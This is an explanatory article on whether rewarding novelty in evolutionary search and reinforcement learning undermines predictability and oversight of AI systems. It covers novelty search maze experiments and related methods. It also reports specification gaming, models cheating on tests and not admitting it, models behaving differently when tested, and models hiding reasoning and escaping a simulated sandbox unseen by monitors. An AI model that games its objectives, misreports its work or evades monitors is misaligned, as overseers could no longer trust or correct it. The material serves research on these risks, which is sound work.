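# Rewarding Novelty and Keeping AI Behavior Predictable

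## What is a reward for novelty, and what do overseers need to predict?

A novelty reward is a score given to an AI system for doing something different from what came before, or something that a prediction missed. Researchers use such scores in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds candidate solutions and keeps some to breed again; in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards; and in the training of language models. They usually do so because a search that only moves towards its goal can get stuck, and collecting unfamiliar results as well sometimes helps it get past the obstacle.

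Oversight means the tests, monitoring and rules by which people check and correct what an AI system does. It requires overseers to be able to say beforehand roughly what a system will do, or at least what it will not do. This requirement is close to the opposite of novelty. The two lead to a dispute because a system is useful for finding what nobody thought of, but people trust it because they know more or less what to expect.

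Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare two cases. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be pivotal. In the other case, an agent controlling a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues put the celebrated move and the failed stacking on a single spectrum, remarking that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

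Neither system was rewarded for novelty. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games and the arm for height, so the behavior that surprised people came from ordinary goal-seeking.

### Objectives, scores and loopholes

Designers start with an objective, the result they want. A computer needs that result as a number, so someone writes a formula that scores each attempt. In reinforcement learning, the score is called a reward and is usually given at each step. In evolutionary computation, a fitness function scores a candidate's whole trial, and the scores determine which candidates reproduce. Optimization is any procedure that repeatedly changes the system to raise the score, using only the score and not the objective itself.

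The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) gives the example of a robot that should keep an office clean and earns fitness for every mess it removes. The robot can raise its score by making more messes to remove. Lehman connects this with Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, and with a French colonial program in Hanoi that paid for rat tails and led people to farm rats. Scoring well on the stated measure in a way its designer did not intend is called specification gaming, or, by many researchers, reward hacking.

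Closing a loophole takes more foresight than it seems. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues would add the requirements that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to leave one of these out, and the omission may do no harm for a long time, because a weak learning algorithm never finds the loophole and ends up somewhere near what the designer meant. A stronger algorithm given the same formula does find it. The damage from a flawed measure can therefore grow as optimization gets stronger, which is an alternative explanation for almost any alarming surprise that people attribute to novelty.

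Gaming is probably more common than published papers suggest. Lehman points out that experimenters usually encounter it during setup, patch the fitness function, perhaps patch it again after a second exploit, and then write up the version that worked.

Large language models have the problem too. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most did not admit it when asked. In December, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The two reports may not measure the same thing. If they do, the rate of gaming can change a good deal in half a year, which is a problem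 for anyone relying on tests from several months earlier.

### Three things people call novelty

To call something new, we need to say what it is new to. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) criticize psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers for using "novel" and "surprising" more or less interchangeably, although detecting them takes different mechanisms. An animal or a program detects novelty by searching its memory for a match, and surprise by comparing what happened with what it expected. "Something can be unanticipated without being un-experienced," they write. For example, seeing a next-door neighbor on a railway platform abroad is surprising even though the face is familiar, while a stranger's face in a crowd is new but not surprising.

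Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. It measures this difference by comparing each candidate with an archive of earlier candidates, so novelty depends on which candidates the archive contains and what it records about them. If the archive records only each robot's final position, two robots that reach the same spot by very different routes count as the same.

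Deviation from a prediction is better called *surprise*. Measuring it requires a predictor, which in a machine is usually the agent's own model of its surroundings. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) defines surprise as "deviation from the expected" and uses it as a separate driver of evolutionary search. Many curiosity rewards are also based on surprise, since the agent's own software generates them when the agent reaches states it could not predict. Others are based on how rarely the agent has visited a state, and these belong with the archive-based measures.

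Barto and colleagues describe several ways to measure surprise. The simplest comes from the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. Suppose a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye. Let *V* be how strongly the animal expects the puff when it hears the tone, and λ the level of expectation that the puff supports once learning is complete. Surprise is the difference λ − *V*, and each trial moves *V* by a fraction of that difference. Surprise is greatest at first, when *V* is 0. After many trials *V* is close to λ and the surprise is almost gone, even though the puff is just as strong.

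A second measure, from Itti and Baldi, is how far an observation *D* shifts an observer's beliefs. For a single hypothesis *M*, the surprise is log₂ [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)], where *P*(*M*) is the hypothesis's probability before the observation and *P*(*M*|*D*) is its probability after. If the observation raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the surprise is 1 "wow", Itti and Baldi's unit. The total surprise is the average over all hypotheses, weighted by their new probabilities. An observation can be rare and new to any archive and still score close to zero, because it barely changes the observer's beliefs.

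The distinction also shows up in human behavior. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity as they made long sequences of choices. The researchers modeled novelty as how rarely a person had encountered a state, regardless of what the person expected, and surprise as how unexpected the state was given the previous state and the chosen action. In their fitted model, novelty drove people to explore, and surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned.

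Randomness in sampling is also different from a reward for novelty. A language model produces text by drawing each word or word piece from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens those probabilities before the draw. A high temperature makes unlikely words more frequent, but it does not reward anything or compare the output with an archive or a prediction. Similarly, a die has shown every face after a few dozen throws, yet the next throw is as hard to predict as the first. The output is new only to a human observer, in the sense that the observer could not have predicted it.

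None of these formulas includes that observer's expectations. A maze robot that stops in a corner no earlier robot has reached earns a high score against the archive, even if the engineer who drew the maze always assumed some robot would end up there. The flipped Lego block astonished people, though no novelty score was involved. So a large novelty reward alone is poor evidence that a system has become hard to predict. Someone also has to show that what is new to the archive or the model is new to the overseer, in a way the overseer needs to worry about.

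### What has to be predictable

Prediction comes in different grades, and the dispute gets muddled when people run them together.

- **Outputs:** saying exactly what a system will do. Press B4 on a vending machine and a particular chocolate bar drops.
- **Rates:** saying how often a system will do a kind of thing. A car insurer has no idea which customers will crash next year and a very good idea how many.
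- **Limits:** saying what a system will never do. Nobody knows which floors an elevator will visit this afternoon, but it will not move with its doors open.

Overseers rarely need to predict individual outputs. Anyone who could predict each of AlphaGo's moves would play as well as AlphaGo and wouldn't need it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Overseers need to predict the rates or limits of a system's behavior for audits, for monitoring and for the rules the system must obey.

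Before release, testers put a system through hundreds or thousands of situations and use the results to predict how often it will behave in certain ways in later use. Even if a forbidden act never occurs in these tests, they can only put an upper bound on its rate, and no number of trials can show that the system will never do it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no forbidden acts in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean trials therefore do not rule out a rate of one forbidden act per thousand uses, or a thousand in a million uses.

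The forecast also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) checked this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to respond. All six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The models behaved better in deployment than the tests suggested, but the test figures still didn't match those for deployment. Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to how models interpreted the test, and their explanation doesn't involve novelty.

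Predictability depends partly on when the novelty reward operates. If it operates only during training and the developer then freezes the system, testers can examine a fixed system, however odd its origins. If the system keeps searching for new behavior while in use, it gradually becomes different from the one the testers examined, and the 3/*n* calculation no longer applies to it.

Monitors watch a system while it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes while working toward an answer. Whoever sets the alarm threshold needs to estimate how often ordinary work triggers the alarm and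 how often misconduct fails to trigger it. Both estimates come from behavior that people have already seen, so new but harmless behavior causes false alarms, which waste reviewers' time and lead them to ignore the monitor, while new harmful behavior can go undetected.

Rules that forbid specific acts are meant to limit what a system does, but they cover only the acts they name. Lehman considers a robot that knocks over a vase on the way to its destination, and calls it unrealistic to write every such contingency into a fitness function in advance. A rule against breaking vases doesn't protect a lamp. Restricting what the system can reach, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection, also covers acts that nobody has imagined, as long as the restriction has no holes. An inventive system is therefore far more likely to get around a list of forbidden acts than a restriction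 on what it can reach.

### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Monitoring was getting more difficult by December 2026, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

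The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working, because a monitor that reads written reasoning can't be used to check reasoning that stays inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

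In another test, AISI instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off and excluded the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated operations. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

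AISI does not trace any of this to novelty rewards. The closest thing to a causal account is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), which examines how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without writing and to control what its written reasoning contains. Better general text prediction, together with some architecture changes, improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. A novelty reward can be part of reinforcement learning, so the result does not rule out novelty rewards as a cause, but it gives no reason to single them out. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, whatever the rewards.

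### Creativity and control

Some people who build inventive systems argue that rewarding novelty conflicts in a specific way with keeping AI predictable. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss open-ended search, which is meant to keep innovating as biological evolution has. They see a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in it, which they explain by distinguishing three levels at which something like a goal exists.

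The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter has in mind, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentive* is the pressure the algorithm applies. *Agent incentives* are what the resulting agents in effect pursue, if those agents can themselves learn. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate these levels by imagining biological evolution as a project to create beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which did not include intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires such as hunger. Hunger kept people alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

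Ordinary machine learning has these gaps too. The Lego arm is an example of the gap between ideal objective and explicit incentive. Ecoffet and colleagues consider rewarding novelty distinctive because it makes that gap wide by design. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, but someone who rewards novelty in the hope of getting intelligence, or a better robot, is relying on a hypothesis about what sort of pressure produces such things, and has less control over what else it produces. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and then waits to see what people invent.

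They also suggest, unlike most work on AI safety, that an open-ended search perhaps *should* produce agents that outgrow the incentives that shaped them. Much of what people value, including art, justice and the care of strangers, arose because humans stopped serving evolution's incentive single-mindedly. But the people who judge that escape a success are the ones who escaped, and a human designer in evolution's place would have lost control.

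It is still debated whether the tension is that deep. The argument is about complex systems in general, and there is evidence on both sides. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations of selection, which shows that the products of an open-ended process such as evolution can respond well to later shaping. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, failed to control it and severely damaged the local ecology. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that small changes at the start of a search may make its products impossible to predict, but they say the search may also have higher-level regularities that people could learn and exploit. Overseers could then predict the rates and limits discussed above, even if they could not predict individual outputs. A year earlier, Lehman had asked whether methods that diverge, with no explicit objective to optimize, raise different safety concerns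 from ordinary machine learning, but he did not answer the question.

A novelty reward belongs to the level of explicit incentives. Blaming it for a loss of oversight requires showing that it makes behavior harder to predict than an ordinary objective would if optimized just as hard. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that would partly answer this: run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy its state, continue each copy with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. Wide divergence would mean that every grade of prediction is difficult, but if the copies keep arriving at the same kinds of behavior by different routes, an overseer could still predict those kinds.

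## How does novelty search work, and how repeatable are its results?

Experimenters have run novelty search many times on the same problem, changing only the random numbers, so there is some evidence of how much its runs differ. The best-known of these experiments, in Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), used simulated robots in a maze. The idea for novelty search came partly from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures and where Stanley once bred a picture of a car from a picture of an alien face.

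### Deceptive problems

Breeding from the best-scoring candidates works when candidates on the way to the goal score well. In a deceptive problem they don't, and pursuing higher scores leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. You have to push them together first, which looks like getting more stuck.

A maze can be deceptive in the same way. Suppose a robot's fitness is how close it is to the goal in a straight line. A robot in a dead end, one wall away from the goal, scores very well, while a robot that heads the other way, along the corridor that eventually leads around to the goal, scores badly and leaves no offspring.

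Whether a maze is deceptive depends as much on the fitness measure as on the layout. If fitness were the walking distance to the goal along the corridors, the blind alley would score badly and fitness would improve steadily along the correct route. But someone would have to know the way through the maze to write that formula. Lehman and Stanley also use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. That makes deception hard to distinguish from difficulty, which matters later, when other researchers ask whether a better objective would have worked.

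### From a robot's final position to a novelty score

Novelty search replaces the fitness function and leaves the rest of the evolutionary algorithm alone. Before the run, the experimenter chooses a behavior descriptor, the few measured features by which two behaviors count as alike or different. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

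1. Let each new candidate act, and record its descriptor.
2. Find the *k* recorded behaviors closest to it, looking in both the archive and the current population.
3. Take the average distance to those *k* neighbors as the candidate's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a set threshold, add the behavior to the archive.
5. Breed new candidates from the most novel ones, with random changes.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbor of *x* and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *k*.

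This example uses *k* = 2, straight-line distance and an archive of three final positions, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and ignores the current population. A robot that stops at (1,1) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbors, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (4,4) is 5 units from both (1,0) and (0,1), so it scores 5. With a threshold of 2, only (4,4) enters the archive. If a second robot stops at (4,4), its two nearest neighbors are the stored copy, at distance 0, and a position 5 units away. Its score is the average, 2.5, which is still above the threshold, so the archive gets a second copy. A third robot at (4,4) scores 0 because both of its nearest neighbors are copies of its own position.

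(Lehman and Stanley squared the distances. The first visit to (4,4) would then have scored 25, and (1,1) would still have scored 1, so distant outliers count for more.)

The same behavior received a reward of 5, then 2.5, then 0, whereas a fitness function would have given it the same score each time. Predicting what novelty search will favor therefore requires the archive as well as the formula. But the archive is just a list, and anyone who has it and the current population can calculate the exact reward for any final position.

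The method seems to work because the reward keeps changing. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* argues that the changing reference set of population and archive helps keep evolvability high, where evolvability is roughly how readily a candidate's offspring behave differently from it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. Early robots fall over, and falling in a new way earns a reward. Once the archive holds a few ways of falling, the only new behavior left is to stay upright for a while.

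The goal still has a limited role. The program checks whether each robot has reached it, since otherwise the run would never stop. The experimenters also knew that the task was to reach a place when they chose the robot's final position as the descriptor. If they had recorded how often the robot turned left instead, there would be little reason to expect it to cross the maze.

### Forty runs through the same maze

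Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that worked as a compass toward the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with an existing method called NEAT, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They used identical settings to compare scoring robots by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and by a random number. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

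The experiments used two maps. The medium map has dead ends near the goal. The hard map is more deceptive because the way to the goal leads through places with much lower fitness. A later test used the hard map with two of its outer walls removed.

| Map | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
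| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | – |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding nothing in particular. Lehman and Stanley also tested a simulated walking robot, and novelty search again did better, producing controllers that walked significantly further than those from objective-based search.

In the maze runs, novelty search predictably solved the enclosed maze and spread its robots out. After forty runs, the true success rate in that maze could be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%, but that range is a useful forecast. In typical runs, the robots' final positions covered both mazes fairly evenly, while the fitness-based robots clustered in the dead ends.

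The time of success was not predictable. Successful novelty search runs tested an average of 35,109 robots on the hard map, with a standard deviation of 30,236, and 18,274 on the medium map, with a standard deviation of 20,447. A standard deviation about as large as the average is typical of waiting for a random event that is equally likely at every moment, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. If the hard-map runs followed that pattern exactly, half of them would succeed after testing between about 10,000 and 49,000 robots, and a run that had already tested 35,000 without success would need, on average, as many more robots as a new run. The average and standard deviation aren't enough to establish that pattern, but the spread is too wide to forecast the time of success narrowly.

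No one could predict which odd intermediate robots would turn out to be ancestors of the successful one, either. Lehman and Stanley's case for novelty search depends on this, because if people knew the useful intermediate robots in advance, they could reward those directly. The finished robots were more predictable. Although the descriptor ignored the route, a successful robot typically went straight through the maze, whichever reward had produced it.

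The medium map allows a fair comparison of how predictable novelty search and fitness-based search, which uses an ordinary objective, are, because both methods always solved it. Fitness-based search needed 56,334 robots on average, with a standard deviation of 48,705. Its timing varied much more than that of novelty search in absolute terms, but slightly less relative to the average (the standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.86, against 1.12). Its networks had 66.74 connections on average with a standard deviation of 56.7, while those from novelty search had 24.6 with a standard deviation of 4.59. Here the search that ignored the goal produced smaller and more uniform networks, which an engineer would probably find easier to inspect.

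The comparison differs on the hard map. One could predict with some confidence that fitness-based search would end in a dead end, but that kind of predictability is not desirable.

### What the walls did

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, down from 39 of 40. The robots could now leave the maze and wander over open ground, where every slightly different direction leads to a new final position. A robot in the enclosed maze soon has to learn to avoid walls to reach anywhere new, but a robot that gets outside can collect rewards indefinitely without learning anything about mazes.

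The walls were therefore responsible for much of the success that one might credit to the algorithm. They, rather than the reward, also set the only firm limit on what the robots would do, since no robot could end up outside the enclosed maze, however novel that would have been. Opening the maze removed novelty search's advantage without giving fitness-based search one. Fitness-based search had 2 successes in 100 in the open maze, which is not significantly different from novelty search's 5.

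Further runs on the enclosed hard map suggest that novelty search does not need a small space of possible behaviors. Lehman and Stanley lengthened the descriptor until it recorded a robot's position 200 times during its trial, which makes 400 numbers and a vast number of possible behaviors. The success of the search was largely unaffected. They attribute this to the way NEAT grows its networks. A pointlessly convoluted path usually takes a complicated network, so the search reaches simpler, more regular paths first.

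Making the descriptor cruder also did little harm. The experimenters laid grids of 24 sizes over the maze and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only four of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 robots. The worst grid, with just 16 squares, needed 117,107 robots on average, about three times the usual number. An archive limited to the latest 250 entries worked as well as an unlimited one, succeeding in all 40 runs.

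Novelty search did do worse when the descriptor treated different behaviors as the same. When the descriptor was the fitness score, two robots in opposite corners counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A designer can therefore get quite different results from the same novelty formula by changing what it compares or by opening up the world the robots move in. Later researchers added explicit constraints, such as minimal criteria that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts.

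### Rewarding deviation from a forecast

*Surprise Search* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2016) changed the search to move away from predicted behavior. The algorithm forecasts where the next generation of robots will end up and rewards robots for ending up somewhere else.

To make the forecast, the program sorts the robots' final positions into clusters in each generation and finds the center of each cluster. It draws a line from a cluster's center two generations ago to its center in the last generation, then extends the line by the same distance. If a center moved from (2,0) to (3,0), the forecast is (4,0). A robot's surprise score is its distance from the nearest forecast point. With only this one cluster, a robot that stops at (4,0) scores 0 even if no robot has ever been there, while one that stops at (1,0) scores 3 even if hundreds have. Surprise search can therefore reward robots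 for returning to places that earlier robots reached, which novelty search discourages.

Gravina and colleagues used Lehman and Stanley's two maps, with 50 runs for each method and a limit of 75,000 robots per run. On the hard map, surprise search succeeded in 49 runs and novelty search in 48. On the medium map, surprise search succeeded in all 50 runs and novelty search in 49. Fitness-based search failed 15 times on the medium map under this tighter limit, and on the hard map it did almost as badly as random selection. A version of surprise search that used random points instead of forecasts also did badly, so the forecasts contributed to the method's success.

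The control condition may be the most useful part for judging repeatability. In it, a different team ran novelty search on the same hard map and succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, close to the original 39 of 40, which is a more direct check than all but a few results in this field have had.

The evidence that surprise search beats novelty search is weaker. On the hard map, surprise search needed 21,390 robots on average (standard deviation 14,519) and novelty search needed 27,167 (standard deviation 18,510). A standard test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Gravina and colleagues also tried many numbers of clusters for surprise search and kept the one that solved the maze most often, but they ran novelty search with its published settings.

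A search that rewarded robots for defying forecasts still brought a robot to the goal in 49 of 50 runs. The forecasts were straight-line guesses about where clusters of robots would be one generation later. An overseer who predicted only that a robot would reach the goal would have been right in nearly every run. The search's success rate was therefore much easier to predict than the individual behaviors it produced.

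### A grid of elites

Novelty search keeps whatever is different, good or bad. Quality diversity search looks for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the most common quality diversity algorithm.

Say an engineer wants fast robots of various builds. She chooses two features, height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, making a grid of 100 cells. The program fills some cells with random designs. Then it repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly changed copy of its design, and measures the copy's height, weight and speed. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, the program puts it there, however slow it is. If the cell is occupied, the program keeps the faster of the two designs. At the end, the engineer has a map of the fastest design found for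 each build.

MAP-Elites has no novelty score, but it always keeps the first design to land in an empty cell. A grid of 100 cells can reward novelty this way at most 100 times. Once a cell is filled, a new design survives there only if it is better than the existing one. The engineer chooses which features define the grid, so she knows beforehand what kinds of difference the program will collect, but not how designs will vary in the features she left out. If the grid sorts robots by height and weight, for example, the robots in one map may move completely differently from those in another.

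If a cell is empty, a robot of that height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may have missed it. Mouret and Clune warn of both possibilities. A map of what a search found is therefore poor evidence of what cannot exist.

Mouret and Clune found that separate runs of MAP-Elites produced different maps, which they attributed to "historical contingency", the lasting effect of early accidents. In every run, though, designs changed smoothly across the map, with neighboring cells holding variations on a theme. They published the paper as a draft with preliminary data, so this is more an observation than a measurement. The algorithm has nevertheless spread widely. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page by Mouret, lists its use in AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering mathematical results, and in testing Meta's Llama 3 language model.

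Another kind of quality diversity keeps the novelty score and adds a second score, local competition, which counts how many of a candidate's nearest neighbors in behavior it outperforms. In *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) tested several such algorithms on 60 computer-generated mazes, with at least 3,000 runs for each algorithm. The version that combined novelty, surprise and local competition solved more mazes, in more runs and with fewer robots, than the others. They point out that earlier maze studies had mostly used no more than four hand-made mazes. Forty runs on one maze show how much the random numbers affect results on that maze, but they are weak evidence about results on other mazes.

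### Candidates that do not repeat themselves

A developer who deploys one robot controller from an archive needs it to repeat what it did when the program stored it, and agreement between runs doesn't ensure that it will. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) call this property reproducibility in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*. Every controller has it in a simulator without randomness. With noisy sensors or loose joints, the same controller can behave differently each time.

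Most algorithms in this family test each candidate once and rely on that result. Flageat and colleagues imagine a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time. If the robot walks in that single test, the algorithm records the controller as able to walk. Among 10,000 such controllers, about 100 would be recorded this way, and because the archive keeps the best score in each cell, lucky results tend to stay. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call the outcome an "illusory" archive, meaning that its candidates look varied and capable until they are retested.

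Any search that trusts single noisy tests can keep lucky scores, whether or not it rewards novelty. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), the grid in MAP-Elites adds another bias, toward candidates whose behavior varies a lot from one test to the next. A steady robot lands in the same cell every time and can only compete there. An erratic robot and its equally erratic offspring land in many cells, including some that are empty because they are hard to reach, so they have more chances to survive. In this case, the pressure for variety does make individual behavior less predictable. An ordinary search for the highest score would not favor erratic movement in this way.

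Testing every candidate several times reduces the bias but leaves computing time for fewer new candidates. Grillotti and colleagues instead repair the archive afterwards. Their program tests each stored candidate repeatedly, finds the cell where its average behavior belongs, and adjusts the candidate so that it lands in that cell more often and performs better there. Then it works outward from the filled cells to the empty ones. The best versions improved reproducibility by at least 20% over standard methods. Flageat and colleagues note that the repair takes about ten times as many tests as other algorithms for noisy problems.

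*Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts a whole archive as reproducible if its total quality, share of cells filled and best score hold up when all its members are tested again.

Some of the unpredictability can't be removed without losing speed, because faster robots may be more likely to fall. Flageat and colleagues compare a controller that reaches full speed and is 80% reproducible to one that reaches 80% of full speed and is 100% reproducible. Which is better depends on how much speed the user would give up for reproducibility, so the researchers built algorithms that take this preference as an input. The resulting archives were generally better even by the usual measures, which suggests that earlier methods had been discarding reproducible candidates that would have been useful ancestors.

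### Replaying digital evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed copying a search partway through and letting the copies run on. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed a similar thought experiment in biology when he asked whether life would turn out the same if its history were replayed. Nobody can replay evolution on Earth, but it is easy to do with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time.

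In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) started ten populations from a single ancestor on the Avida platform. The organisms grew faster if they could perform any of 38 logic functions. All ten populations lived under identical conditions for about 66,000 generations. They all improved, but they reached very different levels of fitness, and the gaps widened over time.

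Bundy and colleagues then took the most common organism from each population at an early, a middle and a late point. Each of these 30 organisms founded ten new populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600 replays. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones. This design separates three influences on the outcome. Adaptation is the average change across all populations. Chance is the variation among the ten replays of one founder, which differ only in their random numbers. History is the variation among groups with different founders.

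Adaptation was the largest influence on fitness after a short history, since selection acts strongly on fitness, but chance still caused replays of the same founder to reach substantially different fitness levels. Chance and history determined nearly all of the outcome for the length of the organisms' programs, which selection had little effect on. An observer could have predicted that fitness would rise, but not by how much, and could have predicted very little about program length.

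History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one. In the environment that still rewarded the old functions, the longest history influenced fitness as much as adaptation did. Where the old functions were no longer rewarded, adaptation came to influence fitness more than even the longest history did within a few thousand time steps. *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) had reported the same pattern in a different kind of digital organism. If this pattern carries over to other searches, an overseer trying to predict a system's behavior would learn more from its history after a small change to its task, and more from what the new task rewards after a large change.

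The accuracy of a forecast also depends on when it is made. Ferguson (2024) replayed digital populations from different points in their past and found that a single mutation could turn the evolution of learning from a rare possibility into a near certainty. A forecast that learning would evolve would usually have been wrong if made before that mutation.

The Avida organisms competed on fitness alone, with no reward for novelty, yet their populations still evolved along different paths. Divergence between runs therefore doesn't show that novelty was rewarded. The maze runs, which had a narrow environment and a single goal, produced rather more consistent results than the Avida runs.

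### Many objectives instead of a novelty reward

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty with one objective, the straight-line distance to the goal. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue that the problem was using only one objective. They split the score into many parts and never add them up.

In their maze, a robot earns points at each moment for progress toward the goal. They divide the floor into 4, 16 or 64 squares and keep a separate total for each square. To choose a parent, lexicase selection puts the squares in random order. It keeps only the robots that did best in the first square, then among those only the ones that did best in the second, and so on until one robot is left or the squares run out. It shuffles the squares again for the next parent. A robot that is poor overall but the best in one remote square becomes a parent whenever that square comes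 first. Robots with different strengths therefore survive, including some that selection by a single total would have eliminated.

The search reached the goal of the deceptive maze only when it used several objectives, and it then got there sooner than MAP-Elites. It also filled the grid with better candidates than MAP-Elites, even though MAP-Elites works directly on filling it. Boldi and colleagues also tried the knight's tour, a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may have to be almost completely rebuilt to include it. Selection on 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites did.

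On the deceptive maze, dividing the score by time, with separate totals for successive stretches of the trial, worked about as well as dividing it by floor square. This suggests that the squares don't help merely by reintroducing the behavior descriptor, which also depends on where the robot has been. The successful methods all maintain a variety of candidates, and rewarding novelty is apparently not the only way to do that.

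The evidence is fairly thin, because each method was run only ten times and the comparison was with MAP-Elites rather than novelty search. Boldi and colleagues also report that quality diversity generally does better when the aim is to explore widely and nothing is deceptive, and that their own method then depends on how one divides the score. They measured how good and how varied the results were, but not whether separate runs found the same solutions, so it remains open whether a search with 64 objectives in shuffled order is any easier to predict than one that rewards novelty.

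## Did rewards for novelty cause the famous surprises of digital evolution?

Researchers in digital evolution, who breed programs and simulated creatures, have long told each other stories about results that surprised them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories, chosen from 90 sent in after a call on the field's mailing lists. The people behind each story are co-authors. The paper defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected.

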